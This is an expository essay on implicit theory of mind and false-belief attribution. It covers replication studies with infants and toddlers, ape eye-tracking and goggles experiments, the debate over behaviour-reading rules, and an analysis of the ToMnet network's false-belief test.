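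Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, tried to build on the watermelon study using a toy tomato and infants about 18 months old. In a first attempt with 43 infants, they looked for an average of 21.0 seconds when the person reached into the empty box, where she should have thought the tomato was, and 18.3 seconds when she reached into the box that held it. The difference was not reliable, and it was in the opposite direction from what would be expected if infants attributed beliefs to her.

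Onishi and Baillargeon then advised them to replace the curtain with doors and to have a visible second person move the tomato. If it moved by itself, infants might suppose that the first person knew it could. With these changes and 79 new infants, the averages were 18.1 and 16.5 seconds, again with no reliable difference.

Knowledge tracking predicts equal looking, but an infant who was not following the scene would also look equally. Powell and colleagues did not include a condition with an informed person to rule this out. They point to other studies that did, in which infants expected an informed person to reach correctly but had no clear expectation about a mistaken person.

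The tasks that asked children to help gave positive results. In one, a woman left a toy tiger in a box. While she was out, someone moved it to a second box and locked both boxes. When she came back and tugged at the first box, 59 of 94 infants went to the box with the tiger. They may have attributed a false belief to her, or they may have seen that she did not know where the tiger was and guessed that she was looking for it.

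A variation by Priewasser and colleagues, which Powell and colleagues discuss, helps to separate these explanations. It adds a third box that has always been empty, and the person pulls at that one. Someone who believes her toy is in the first box has no reason to look for it in the empty one, so an infant who attributed this belief to her should help her open the empty box. Infants instead treated her as searching for the toy, as they might if they thought she did not know where it was.

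Powell and colleagues also let two- and three-year-olds warn an adult that his toy had moved. The two-year-olds pointed or spoke up an average of 2.16 times per trial when he had missed the move and 0.97 times when he had seen it. For the three-year-olds, the figures were 1.53 and 0.72. Each group had only 16 children, but both groups clearly distinguished between an adult who knew where the toy was and one who did not.

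### A larger test of knowledge and ignorance

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories, set out to test whether toddlers' eye movements reflect even this simpler distinction. Its members included researchers who had reported belief attribution in infants and others who had failed to replicate it. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes the animated film they made. One character flees through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one arm and hides in the box there, then moves to the box at the other exit. A second character has either watched every move or been away while the first hid. This character then enters the tunnel in pursuit, and the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at while the chaser is out of sight.

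*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 703 adults in the analysis looked ahead differently depending on whether a chaser knew where its target was. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where the chaser would go when it was just following its goal, so the method could detect predictions at this age, which the older films had done poorly.

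This result is a problem for knowledge tracking as well as belief attribution. If toddlers routinely kept track of which facts others know, a sample this large should have shown signs of it. But Powell and colleagues found that two-year-olds do act on what an adult knows or doesn't know when the adult needs their help. The toddlers who watched the chase may have noticed what the chaser missed without using it to direct their gaze. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the result reflects the toddlers' understanding or the demands of the task.

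Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested another theory in which the infant needs no second picture. On this theory, young infants remember events best when they witness them with someone else. If an object moves while the other person can't see it, the infant fails to update its memory and remembers the object where that person last saw it. The infant's single picture therefore follows the other person's view instead of the infant's own.

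Tebbe and colleagues measured the pupils of 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds, because pupils widen with surprise and mental effort. In a film, an object moved from one hiding place to another, either in view of a woman or hidden from her by a curtain. It then reappeared from one of the two places. When the woman had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened more if the object came out of its actual location than if it came out of the other place. The data were about 16 times more likely with a real difference than with none. The eighteen-month-olds were more surprised when the object came out of the wrong place, so they seem to have remembered its location correctly.

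The nine-month-olds' memory error is less certain than these figures suggest. When the woman had seen the move, they were hardly surprised when the object reappeared from the wrong place, so the control condition did not show that they remembered where it was. The error also did not help them predict what she would do. In films where she reached for the object, the nine-month-olds were surprised if an informed woman reached into the empty place but had no clear expectation about a mistaken woman, which fits knowledge tracking. The 18-month-olds looked towards the object's real location before she acted, whether or not she knew it was there, which fits reality tracking.

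### The rule that an actor who did not see will go wrong

Fabricius and colleagues argue that many four- and five-year-olds pass the Sally-Anne test only by assuming that an actor who did not see will look in the wrong place. If so, these children should fail true-belief tasks in which the actor has seen everything but has been away and come back. Younger children, who go by the object's real location, should pass the true-belief tasks but fail the Sally-Anne test. Only children who attribute beliefs should pass both.

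In 2010, Fabricius and colleagues reported that three-year-olds did well on true-belief tasks, four- and five-year-olds did badly, and six-year-olds did well again. On their account, passing the usual false-belief test at four shows that a child has begun to link seeing with success, and an understanding of belief comes about two years later.

Rakoczy and colleagues have proposed another explanation for the dip. By four or five, children may find it odd that an adult asks where a well-informed person will look, because the answer is so obvious, and may suspect a trick. On this view, they understand the actor but misread the question, so they should answer correctly when it comes up naturally in a game or a story. If they are using the rule instead, they should still get it wrong.

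The experiment with the bear on the slides provides some evidence about slightly younger children. The rule predicts that they will hold the sieve at the empty box whenever the bear has missed something. They showed no preference for the empty box when the bear was mistaken and preferred the full box when it was ignorant, so they do not seem to have used the rule.

Barone and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty. A child who attributes beliefs should be sure where a mistaken bear will go and unsure about an ignorant one. The children took an average of 0.60 seconds to move the sieve for the mistaken bear and 0.75 seconds for the ignorant one, but the difference was not reliable. Barone and colleagues caution that the ignorance condition may have confused the children, because the bear could have overheard what was going on and because they had to choose a slide when neither was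 correct.

About a quarter of the younger children and 81% of the older ones passed a standard false-belief test in the same session. Where they held the sieve was unrelated to whether they passed, although children who first looked towards the empty box when the bear was mistaken were somewhat more likely to pass. If the game and the question both measured an understanding of belief, children who succeeded at one should have succeeded at the other more consistently.

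### The reply from those who think infants attribute beliefs

Some researchers argue that infants can already attribute beliefs, but that the demands of a task can hide this ability. Answering a question about what somebody will do takes language, memory and self-control, and a toddler who uses these to answer may have little left for thinking about that person's belief. This would explain why three-year-olds fail when an experimenter asks them, while infants who only had to watch succeeded in some studies.

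The failed replications are harder to explain on this view, since those infants also only had to watch. One possible explanation is that where people look is an unreliable guide to what they expect. Kampis and colleagues cite a study in which even adults did not look ahead to the correct place when the object moved to the other box, although they did when it left the scene. Adults can easily work out what a mistaken person will do, so where they looked when the object moved to the other box must not have reflected what they expected. The same may be true of two-year-olds.

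Another answer is that the films give viewers little reason to care. In most of them, a stranger looks for an object for her own benefit. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, points out that even adults rarely think about a stranger's beliefs in such a setting. Beliefs matter more when one person's act affects another. Someone who throws away a bag containing another person's lunch is cruel if she knew what was inside, but has made an honest mistake if she thought the bag was empty. Toddlers might show more understanding in scenes like this than in scenes about a ball and two boxes.

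Powell and colleagues accept that knowledge tracking does not explain every positive result with one-year-olds. But they twice failed to reproduce published successes, using much larger samples than the original studies. They think it more likely that 18-month-olds do not reliably predict actions from false beliefs than that small differences in procedure hid the ability both times.

An explanation based on task demands also has to account for why those demands interfere so much more with attributing beliefs than with attributing knowledge. Quillien and Taylor-Davies argue that their model can explain this difference without denying that infants can attribute beliefs. An observer that can represent beliefs may still fall back on tags when a confusing question or a busy scene uses up its capacity. A false-belief test would then measure the observer's spare capacity at the time, and a failure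 would not settle whether it could represent beliefs under easier conditions.

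## Why a rule about observable cues can match a belief attribution

In the comparison of test conditions with three boxes, one behaviour rule made the same predictions as belief attribution in every condition. The rule was that the actor goes to the box where it last saw the item, or to any box if it never saw the item. Adding more conditions would not end this match. An observer can't see a belief, so it has to attribute one from cues it can see, such as whether Sally was watching when the marble went into the basket. Another observer could predict behaviour directly from those cues without attributing a belief.

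The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues pressed this objection against experiments on chimpanzees, and the philosopher Robert Lurz gave it a general form. In a 2011 passage reproduced in *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, a set of lecture slides, Lurz argues that for every hypothesis that an animal reads minds, there is a "complementary" hypothesis that it reads only behaviour, based on the same cues and making the same predictions. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

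### Building the rival for Sally and Anne

Lurz has a recipe for constructing the rival, which Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, sets out in three steps. Applied to Sally, it goes like this:

1. Start with the mindreading explanation. The observer thinks Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and expects people to search where they believe a thing to be.
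2. Find the observable grounds for attributing that belief. Sally watched the marble go into the basket, and she was out of the room when Anne moved it.
3. Put the grounds in place of the belief. Someone who watches an object go into one place, and does not watch it move to another, will go to the first place to get it.

Josef Perner formulated almost exactly this rule in 2010, as Heyes notes. Sally's wish to have the marble is unobservable too, so a complete version would replace that with a cue, such as the experimenter saying that she will look for it.

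In symbols, let s be the cues, b = f(s) the belief that the observer attributes because of them, and r = g(b) the action it then predicts. The rival uses one rule, h, with

h(s) = g(f(s)).

For any set of cues, h gives the same answer as f followed by g. A hidden change can separate belief attribution from reality tracking, because they use different information, but not from h, which accounts for the change in the same way.

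### Cruder rules that a good control excludes

Roche explains in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection* that a behaviour rule is complementary to a mindreading hypothesis only if it uses exactly the observations on which the attribution would rest. Lurz calls other rules minimal. Most behaviour rules are minimal, and they are easier to test than complementary ones because an experimenter can vary the observations they leave out.

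Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk suggested such a rule in 2003 for the experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. Under this rule, the dominant will probably go after the food if it was present and facing it, and otherwise probably won't. *The Behaviour Reading Demon*, a companion set of slides, points out that the rule fails for a misinformed dominant, which was present and facing the food when the food first went behind a bag. The rule treats that animal like an informed one, but the subordinates got more of the fruit when their rival was misinformed than when it was informed. One could repair the rule by requiring that the dominant was facing the food when the food reached its current place. Each repair of this kind adds a cue and brings the rule closer to the complementary rule.

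*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) used a design that excludes several minimal rules at once. The team adapted the two-window film that Southgate and colleagues had shown to two-year-olds, making it more dramatic to hold the apes' attention. In one experiment, a man hunts King Kong, a costumed ape-like character who has hidden in one of two haystacks. In the other, King Kong steals a stone and puts it in one of two boxes.

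Like the children's film, the stone film had one version in which the man sees the move from A to B and one in which he misses it. In both versions, the stone is gone before he comes back. In the first version, King Kong touches A again after the move. The table shows where each rule would lead an ape to look as the man reaches between the boxes.

| Rule | Man saw the move (believes B) | Man missed the move (believes A) |
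|---|---|---|
| The first hiding place | A | A |
| The last hiding place | B | B |
| The last place the man attended to | A | A |
| The last place King Kong acted on | B | B |
| Where the stone really is | Neither | Neither |
| Where the man last saw the stone | B | A |

In the haystack experiment, 30 of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks while the man approached, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he should have expected King Kong to be. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time. In the stone experiment, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The 29 apes that took part in both experiments reliably favoured the correct place, both overall and in each version. The films stopped before the mistaken man searched anywhere, so the apes could not learn during the study what he would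 do.

Only the last rule in the table fits these results. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could explain every false-belief test in which an object changes place, but they doubt that it accounts for the whole range of evidence on apes.

### Attention and memory as alternatives

Heyes thinks the debate about rules takes some alternatives too seriously, because any conditional sentence a researcher can think up counts as a behaviour rule, even without evidence that an animal uses it. She also thinks researchers neglect well-studied processes of attention, perception and memory that respond to colours, shapes and movements and are not specific to other agents. When these processes produce behaviour that looks like mindreading, Heyes calls it submentalising.

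In one of her examples, adults had to say how many dots were on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a human figure in the middle of the room could see fewer dots than they could, as if they were automatically working out what the figure saw. But when other researchers replaced the figure with an arrow, the effect was just as strong. The figure may simply have drawn attention to one side of the room, as an arrow does.

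Heyes proposed a similar explanation for the stone film. The man wore a bright green shirt. An ape might associate the shirt with the box that held the stone when the shirt was last on screen, and look at that box when the shirt reappears. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) tested this by replacing the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. If the shirt's colour was enough to guide the apes, they should have looked at the same box as before.

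Of 43 apes, 22 looked at either box, and 14 of these looked first at the one that held the stone when the semicircle was last present. That is not reliably better than chance, but it is also not reliably worse than the original 17 out of 22, so first looks alone are weak evidence that the apes treated the two films differently. The apes also looked at the boxes less often than in the original (51% of cases compared with 73%), although they had followed the earlier events closely. This suggests that they were less inclined to anticipate anything when no agent was involved. The control therefore counts against the green-shirt explanation, but not against the rule about where the man last saw the stone, since a semicircle doesn't see anything.

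### Goggles, blindfolds and barriers

In 1998, Heyes proposed what is now known as the goggles test. The observer tries out an unfamiliar object, such as a pair of goggles or a screen, and learns whether the object is see-through. Then an actor uses the object. If the observer has never watched anyone else with it, the observer cannot have learned how people behave when they wear the goggles or stand behind the screen, so its only clue to what the actor can see is its own experience.

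In *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?*, Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave 18-month-olds either an opaque blindfold or one that looked the same but that they could see through. The infants then watched a film in which a woman put on a blindfold before an object disappeared. Only those who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where she had last seen the object. The researchers stress that the infants had no chance beforehand to watch themselves or anyone else wearing the blindfolds.

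Chimpanzees did not adjust their begging or gaze following to whether a person's visor or mask was see-through, but they did better when competing. In *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015), they tried to steal food more often from behind a screen they knew to be opaque than from behind an identical-looking one they had seen through.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with the stone film. They assigned 47 apes to two groups. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing the apes objects and food beside and behind a white cloth barrier. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked the same from a distance.

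The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same film. The man sees King Kong put an object in one box and then hides behind the barrier, with his legs showing. King Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. If the barrier is opaque, he should believe that the object is in the first box, but if it is see-through, he knows the object is gone and has no reason to favour either box.

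Kano and colleagues compared how long the apes looked at each box, using the score

(time on first box − time on other box) / (time on both).

An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the other for one would score 0.5. The 13 apes in the opaque group that looked at either box favoured the first, while the 17 in the see-through group had no reliable preference. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). Because all the apes saw the same film, neither a preference for a particular hiding place nor any cue in the man's behaviour can explain the difference. The two groups had also paid about equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements.

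However, the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, the measure used for the 2016 result. Kano and colleagues reply that total looking time has given more consistent results in studies of humans too. The result needs repeating because the study had 30 usable apes and found an effect on only one of two measures. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a similar test in dogs.

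Even if the ape result holds up, a rule can account for it. Kano and colleagues describe one themselves, in which agents search in the last place to which they had a line of sight, and the observer has learned from experience whether a barrier blocks that line. An ape could learn that the cloth blocks lines of sight much as it learns that a wall does, and then apply what it already knows about how agents behave around such barriers.

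Roche identifies another way for the rule to survive. An observer's own experience can be one of the grounds for attributing a mental state to someone else, so the rival can use it as well. For example, a teacher might predict that a student will call two lines unequal in a visual illusion. The teacher could reason that the lines look unequal to the student. But the teacher could also rely on the rule that if lines look unequal to *me*, and the student's eyes are open and facing them, the student will say they are unequal. The rule refers to the teacher's own mental state but attributes nothing to the student. (This rival makes sense only if knowing one's own mind and knowing other minds are separate abilities, which some philosophers deny.)

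### Things that look different from what they are

Lurz also thinks the goggles test fails to solve the logical problem, because seeing something correlates too closely with having a clear line of sight to it. He proposed testing whether an animal understands that something can look different to another individual from how it really is.

In his design, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee first learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. The subordinate sees that the dominant takes the yellow bananas it can see and ignores the orange ones. Then only the subordinate handles toys behind transparent barriers. A clear barrier leaves colours unchanged, but a red one makes yellow things look orange. In the test, a yellow banana sits behind a red barrier and an orange one behind a clear barrier. Both are on the subordinate's side, so it sees their true colours. If it understands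 that the yellow banana looks orange to the dominant, it should feel safe to take it. If it follows a rule about lines of gaze, it should avoid the yellow banana, because the dominant has a clear line of gaze to it and should want it.

Buckner replies that a full application of Lurz's recipe would produce a stronger rival than this rule, because it would also include the colour of the barrier, which is another observable cue. From the toys, the subordinate could learn to treat "a yellow thing behind a red barrier" as equivalent to "an orange thing in plain view". It has already seen the dominant ignore orange bananas in plain view, so it can predict that the dominant will also ignore a yellow banana behind a red barrier. To make this prediction, the subordinate must group situations abstractly, but it doesn't have to think about how anything looks to the dominant.

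Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) tried a related test with two sticks of food in *Differing views*. The chimpanzee could see that the sticks were the same size, but one looked bigger to its competitor. In the first experiment, the chimpanzees also preferred one of the sticks in a control condition, so they may have expected the competitor to share their own preference. When a follow-up removed this preference, they chose at random. It is therefore doubtful whether chimpanzees have yet passed this kind of test, so the two sides may have no success to explain.

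Buckner points out that the sceptic's reasoning would also deny people a concept of a cow. People recognize cows by their look, mooing and smell, and a well-disguised horse with a hidden loudspeaker would fool them, so by that reasoning they have only a concept of a certain combination of sights, sounds and smells. Buckner draws the more general lesson that any theory of what a representation is about must explain how it can be about a thing and not just the evidence for it. Researchers who disagree about that explanation will also disagree about whether an ape represents seeing, however well designed the experiment.

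### Whether fitting the data is enough

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, rejects the objection's assumption that a result can't favour mindreading if a rule fits it equally well. She argues that a result is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that can't detect changes of less than a kilogram. The readings are good evidence that she lost less than five kilograms. They also fit the claim that she lost less than half a kilogram, but they are no evidence for it, because the scale would have shown the same weight if she had lost slightly more.

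Halina argues that each experiment could have counted against the mindreading hypothesis, since the animals might have treated the conditions alike, but that neither outcome would have counted against the behaviour-reading hypothesis. Its defenders would have taken failure as support, and they wrote a rule to fit the results when the animals succeeded. Halina compares them to a man who shoots at a board and then draws the target around the holes. She would take a rule seriously as an alternative only if there were independent evidence for it.

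Halina's argument is a strong reply to the general claim that some rule must be responsible, but it works less well against a rule stated in advance. In 2005, eleven years before Krupenye and colleagues published the ape films, Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed that infants might expect people to search for a thing where they last saw it. That rule also predicted where the apes would look, and the apes could have proved it wrong by looking elsewhere. The films were therefore a severe test of whether apes keep track of what the man saw, but not of whether they do so by attributing a belief, because apes using the rule would have looked in the same place. Halina's argument has more force against the version with learned lines of sight, which needed an extra clause to cover the barrier.

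*Three Responses to the Logical Problem* accepts that the problem is a form of scepticism but finds a gap in Halina's conclusion. Dogs, ringtailed lemurs and marmosets also change their behaviour according to what others can see. An animal might track mental states in many situations without representing them, so success in a variety of tests does not by itself show what the animal represents.

### One variable or many rules

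The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a criterion for mindreading that *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes as the closest thing to common ground in this debate. By this criterion, a mindreader treats many different cues as signs of one underlying state and uses that state to predict many different actions. Psychologists do the same when they posit thirst to explain why depriving a rat of water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt affects both how much it drinks and how hard it works for water.

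With n cues and m actions, an observer that learns a direct rule for each cue and action pair needs n × m links, while one that connects them all through a single variable needs n + m. With one cue and one action, the direct rule is simpler because it needs one link instead of two. With two of each, both methods need four links, and with three of each, the variable needs six links instead of nine. A single false-belief test has one kind of hidden change and one kind of response, so this argument favours the direct rule.

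More varied evidence makes the argument stronger. Halina's *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015) rests its case for chimpanzees on this variety. Chimpanzees treat a person as not seeing something if the person faces away, has closed eyes or is behind an opaque barrier, and these situations have little in common except that the person can't see. The apes' actions vary too, as *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* adds helping to the evidence from where apes look. But these results come from separate experiments, and the apes could have responded to a different cue in each.

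If an observer uses a variable rather than a list of links, learning that a new cue indicates the same state should also change all its predictions at once, including for actions it has never seen follow that cue. Heyes warns that simple learning can produce the same result. Experiments with rats show that an animal can respond to a new cue as if it were an old one when the two are similar or the animal has often met them together.

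The timing of success also matters. In a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, two chimpanzees learned to take advice from a person who had been in the room when food was hidden rather than from one who had been outside. The researchers then kept both people in the room and put a bag over one person's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag, but they chose at random in the first five, so they had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

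A sufficiently general rule may contain a variable that works much like a belief. For example, an observer might store "where Sally last saw the marble" and use it to predict where she will search, what she will say and whether she will be surprised. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly call such a record a registration, a relation between an agent, an object and a place. Registrations are more limited than beliefs. For instance, a registration can be wrong about where an object is but not about *what* the object is, so Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes with an actor who mistakes one object for another.

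For any observer, including an artificial one, the disagreement about h and g(f(s)) is therefore about what happens between the cues and the prediction. One passed test can't settle it, because both give the same prediction. If the observer succeeds with new cues and new actions from the first trial, it is less likely to be using a long list of separate links between cues and actions, provided it hasn't already learned those links elsewhere. Researchers rarely know enough about an ape's or a raven's past to be sure of that. With a neural network, they can choose the training examples and hold back particular combinations of cues and actions. They can also look inside the network for a quantity that tracks what the actor last saw, and change it to test whether the network's predictions about the actor change too.

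## What a network learns when it is trained only to predict behaviour

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict simulated actors from recordings of the behaviour of such actors. They did not program in any concept of belief or tell the network how far an actor could see. In a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, the network's predictions hardly changed when objects swapped places out of the actor's sight. The researchers concluded that it had implicitly learned that actors can hold false beliefs. But a simpler rule about distance would give much the same result, and the way they scored the test makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

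### How ToMnet works

In each example, ToMnet receives recordings of one actor in past mazes and has to predict what that actor will do in a new one. The actors used at test time did not appear in training, so ToMnet must infer what kind of actor each one is from a few recordings. Its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, encode general information about actors. It encodes what it infers about a particular actor in two sets of numbers, called embeddings, which it computes afresh for each example.

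The network has three parts:

- The character net processes complete recordings of the actor's past episodes, of which there are four in the false-belief experiments. It turns each recording into eight numbers and adds up the results. This embedding can capture lasting traits, such as which object the actor prefers.
- The mental net processes the current episode up to the present step. Its embedding has 32 numbers for each cell of the maze, so it has room to store where things were earlier.
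- The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze and makes the predictions.

A recording contains the position of every wall and object, the actor's position and the action it took at each step. ToMnet therefore receives the whole maze as input, including parts the actor can't see, and the input doesn't mark where the actor's view ends.

The prediction net has three outputs. It gives a probability for each possible next action (up, down, left, right or stay) and a probability that the actor will consume each object before the episode ends. It also predicts the actor's future positions, in a form called the successor representation:

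SR(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ · [1 if the actor is in cell s after k steps, otherwise 0]

Z makes the values for all cells add up to 1. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later positions count. ToMnet makes this prediction for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.99, a position 20 steps ahead counts 82% as much as the present one, while at 0.5 it counts for almost nothing.

Training penalizes the network more when it assigns a lower probability to what the actor did. None of the training targets is a belief, although Rabinowitz and colleagues later added a version that also predicts beliefs.

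### From actors that see everything to actors with a small window

In the early experiments, the actors saw the whole maze and computed the best route to the object they preferred. From one recording of an actor, ToMnet could predict which object that actor would seek in a new maze. In one experiment, a fifth of the actors incurred a heavy penalty for each move and so usually took the nearest object. If the recording showed an actor making a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that the actor would seek the same object again from any starting point. If the actor had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction that the actor would seek it again was less certain.

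The network did this without a mental net, because it only had to make predictions for the start of a new episode. These results are about preferences and costs. They can't show whether the network represents beliefs, because an actor that sees everything has only true beliefs.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then studied actors that were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error to earn rewards. Some were blind. Others saw a 5×5 window centred on their own position, at most 25 of the maze's 121 cells, and only some of the sighted actors had a memory. An actor needs memory to act on a false belief of the Sally-Anne kind, because it has to return to a place it can no longer see.

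The mental net improved predictions for these actors. Without either embedding, the network's average penalty for predicting the next action of unfamiliar actors was 1.12. The character net alone reduced this to 0.86, and adding the mental net reduced it to 0.73. When the researchers gave the prediction net a mental embedding from a different example, the penalty rose to 1.20, so the network was relying on what had happened earlier in the episode. It could do this without representing beliefs. For instance, a blind actor keeps going until it hits a wall, so its last few moves are a good guide to its next one.

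### The swap experiment

The false-belief experiment used 11×11 mazes with four objects and a subgoal. The actor earned the most by reaching the subgoal, then consuming its preferred object. Consuming any other object ended the episode. When the actor stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places at random.

The actors had memory and a 5×5 window, so they could see changes up to two cells away. If a swap happened entirely outside the window, the actor's input was the same as if there had been no swap, so the swap could not affect its next action. The actors had experienced swaps during their own training and learned to correct course when they found that an object had gone.

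ToMnet learned from 40 actors and was tested on 40 others, but there was less variety than this suggests because each group came from only ten separately trained networks. The researchers made four versions of each network by relabelling the objects in its input, so that an actor that preferred blue objects would behave like one that preferred pink.

They first built a maze by hand. The actor saw its preferred object, moved away to the subgoal, and would normally then turn left to go back. By making the path longer, the researchers could put the object out of sight before the swap. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

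drop = (P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)) / P(left | no swap)

They then ran a broader test on randomly generated mazes, keeping only episodes in which the actor had seen its preferred object before it reached the subgoal. For each episode they compared the action probabilities with and without a swap, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a)), where M = (P + Q)/2

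P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and a ranges over the actions. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it because the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes unstable when one distribution gives an outcome almost no probability.

Suppose an actor goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and a visible swap reverses these probabilities. The probability of going left then drops by 75%, and the divergence is about 0.28. Both measures show that the probabilities changed, but only the drop shows which action became less likely.

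### What ToMnet predicted

In the hand-built maze, a visible swap made the actors much less likely to turn back, and a swap out of sight had no effect. ToMnet predicted this pattern, and it also did so in the broader test, though less sharply. The actors' next actions changed only if the swap was within two cells, whereas the network's predictions changed gradually less with distance and still changed a little for swaps the actor couldn't see.

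As in the three-box example, hidden changes were too rare for the network to gain much from a sharp boundary, so a soft one is not surprising. Swaps happened in at most a tenth of episodes. If every new arrangement was equally likely, the preferred object stayed in place in a quarter of these, so it moved in at most 7.5% of all episodes, and the actor saw some of these moves.

ToMnet also correctly predicted that swaps out of the actor's sight would affect where the actor went later. An actor that returns to the old place and doesn't find its object has to look elsewhere.

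In another version, the actors had windows of different sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9. The network had to infer from past behaviour how far each actor could see, and it correctly predicted that those with larger windows would react to more distant swaps. It also learned that when a swap happened right beside them, actors with a 3×3 window changed their next action more than the others did. Rabinowitz and colleagues suspect this is because these actors could lose sight of the object after a single step, while those with larger windows could wait a step before reacting. The next action is therefore an imperfect sign of what an actor believes, since the actor may have noticed a swap but not yet responded.

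A version of ToMnet trained without any swaps produced much the same results, which surprised the researchers most. They concluded that just observing competent actors with limited views can teach a network that actors rely on their own lasting representations of the world, even mistaken ones. They credited this experience, not anything special about ToMnet's design.

### Whether a rule about distance would explain the results

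An observer that used only the maze cells within two steps of the actor could change its prediction after a swap inside this area, but not after a swap outside it, which would leave its input unchanged. This observer would reproduce the main pattern for the next action without storing anything about where the actor saw its object.

The network could also be quite wrong about what the actor will do. Both measures compare an observer's prediction after a swap with its own prediction without one. If an actor turns left 80% of the time in both cases, and the observer predicts 30% in both, both score zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the network's scores beside the actors', but these scores can match even when the network's predictions differ greatly from the actors' behaviour.

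The actor's view is a fixed square around it, so distance alone determines whether it can see a swap. A test that varies the distance therefore can't show whether the actor didn't see the change or the change was too far away to matter yet. A score near zero also can't distinguish false belief from ignorance, because an actor that never saw its preferred object would not react to an unseen swap either.

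Some of ToMnet's results exclude simpler strategies. A network that tracked reality would predict, as soon as a swap happened, that the actor would go to the object's new location. One that tracked knowledge by treating an actor as ignorant once it had missed a change would be less certain that the actor would turn back. In both cases, unseen swaps would change the predictions more than they changed ToMnet's. The results with mixed windows rule out a strategy that applies the same fixed distance to every actor, and the predictions about later positions show that the network did not ignore distant cells altogether.

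But a slightly richer rule about distance would fit all of this, in which an actor reacts immediately to changes within its own range and only later to changes further away. The network could learn an actor's range from past behaviour, just as it learns which object the actor prefers. This rule does not specify where the actor thinks the object is.

The version trained without swaps is harder to interpret. In its training mazes, objects the actor had seen never moved, so the actor was either right about an object's location or ignorant of it. The network could learn that actors are not drawn to objects they have never been near, and this alone might make its predictions insensitive to distant changes.

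A more favourable explanation is that the mental net may have stored an object's position when the actor passed it. To predict which distant object an actor will return to, the network must combine the actor's path with the positions of the objects. A stored position would stay the same after a swap, so the network would predict a return to the old place. The training would not have required this solution over one that used the object's current position, but the network might have found it anyway.

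A better comparison would keep the final maze and the actor's position the same and vary only what the actor saw earlier. Suppose the actor is on the subgoal, with corridors leading left, right and up. Its preferred object is now at the end of the upper corridor, out of sight. The table shows the next move each kind of observer would predict.

| What the actor saw earlier | Observer that uses only nearby cells | Reality tracking | Observer that uses the last place seen |
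|---|---|---|---|
| The object on the left | Same in all three cases | Up | Left |
| The object on the right | Same in all three cases | Up | Right |
| Never saw the object | Same in all three cases | Up | No preference |
| *Does an unseen swap change the prediction?* | *No* | *Yes* | *No* |

The published measures correspond to the bottom row, so they can't distinguish an observer that uses only nearby cells from one that uses the place where the actor last saw the object. The direction of the predicted move would distinguish them. The hand-built maze came close to testing this, because the actor had seen its object on the left. The researchers could have reported the probability the network gave to "left" and added a maze with the object on the right. Success would still fit the behaviour rule that actors go where they last saw the object, but it would show that the network keeps track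 of that place.

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, make a related criticism of research on theory of mind in neural networks. They are concerned that networks may score well by using shortcuts, simple decision rules that don't involve the process the researchers wanted to study. They list ToMnet's false-belief test among the tasks that a network might solve from positions and distances. They also list a simulation by some of them, in which one agent learned to avoid food that a dominant agent could see. The learning agent might have used only the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food. They state that they have not shown that any of the networks used these shortcuts.

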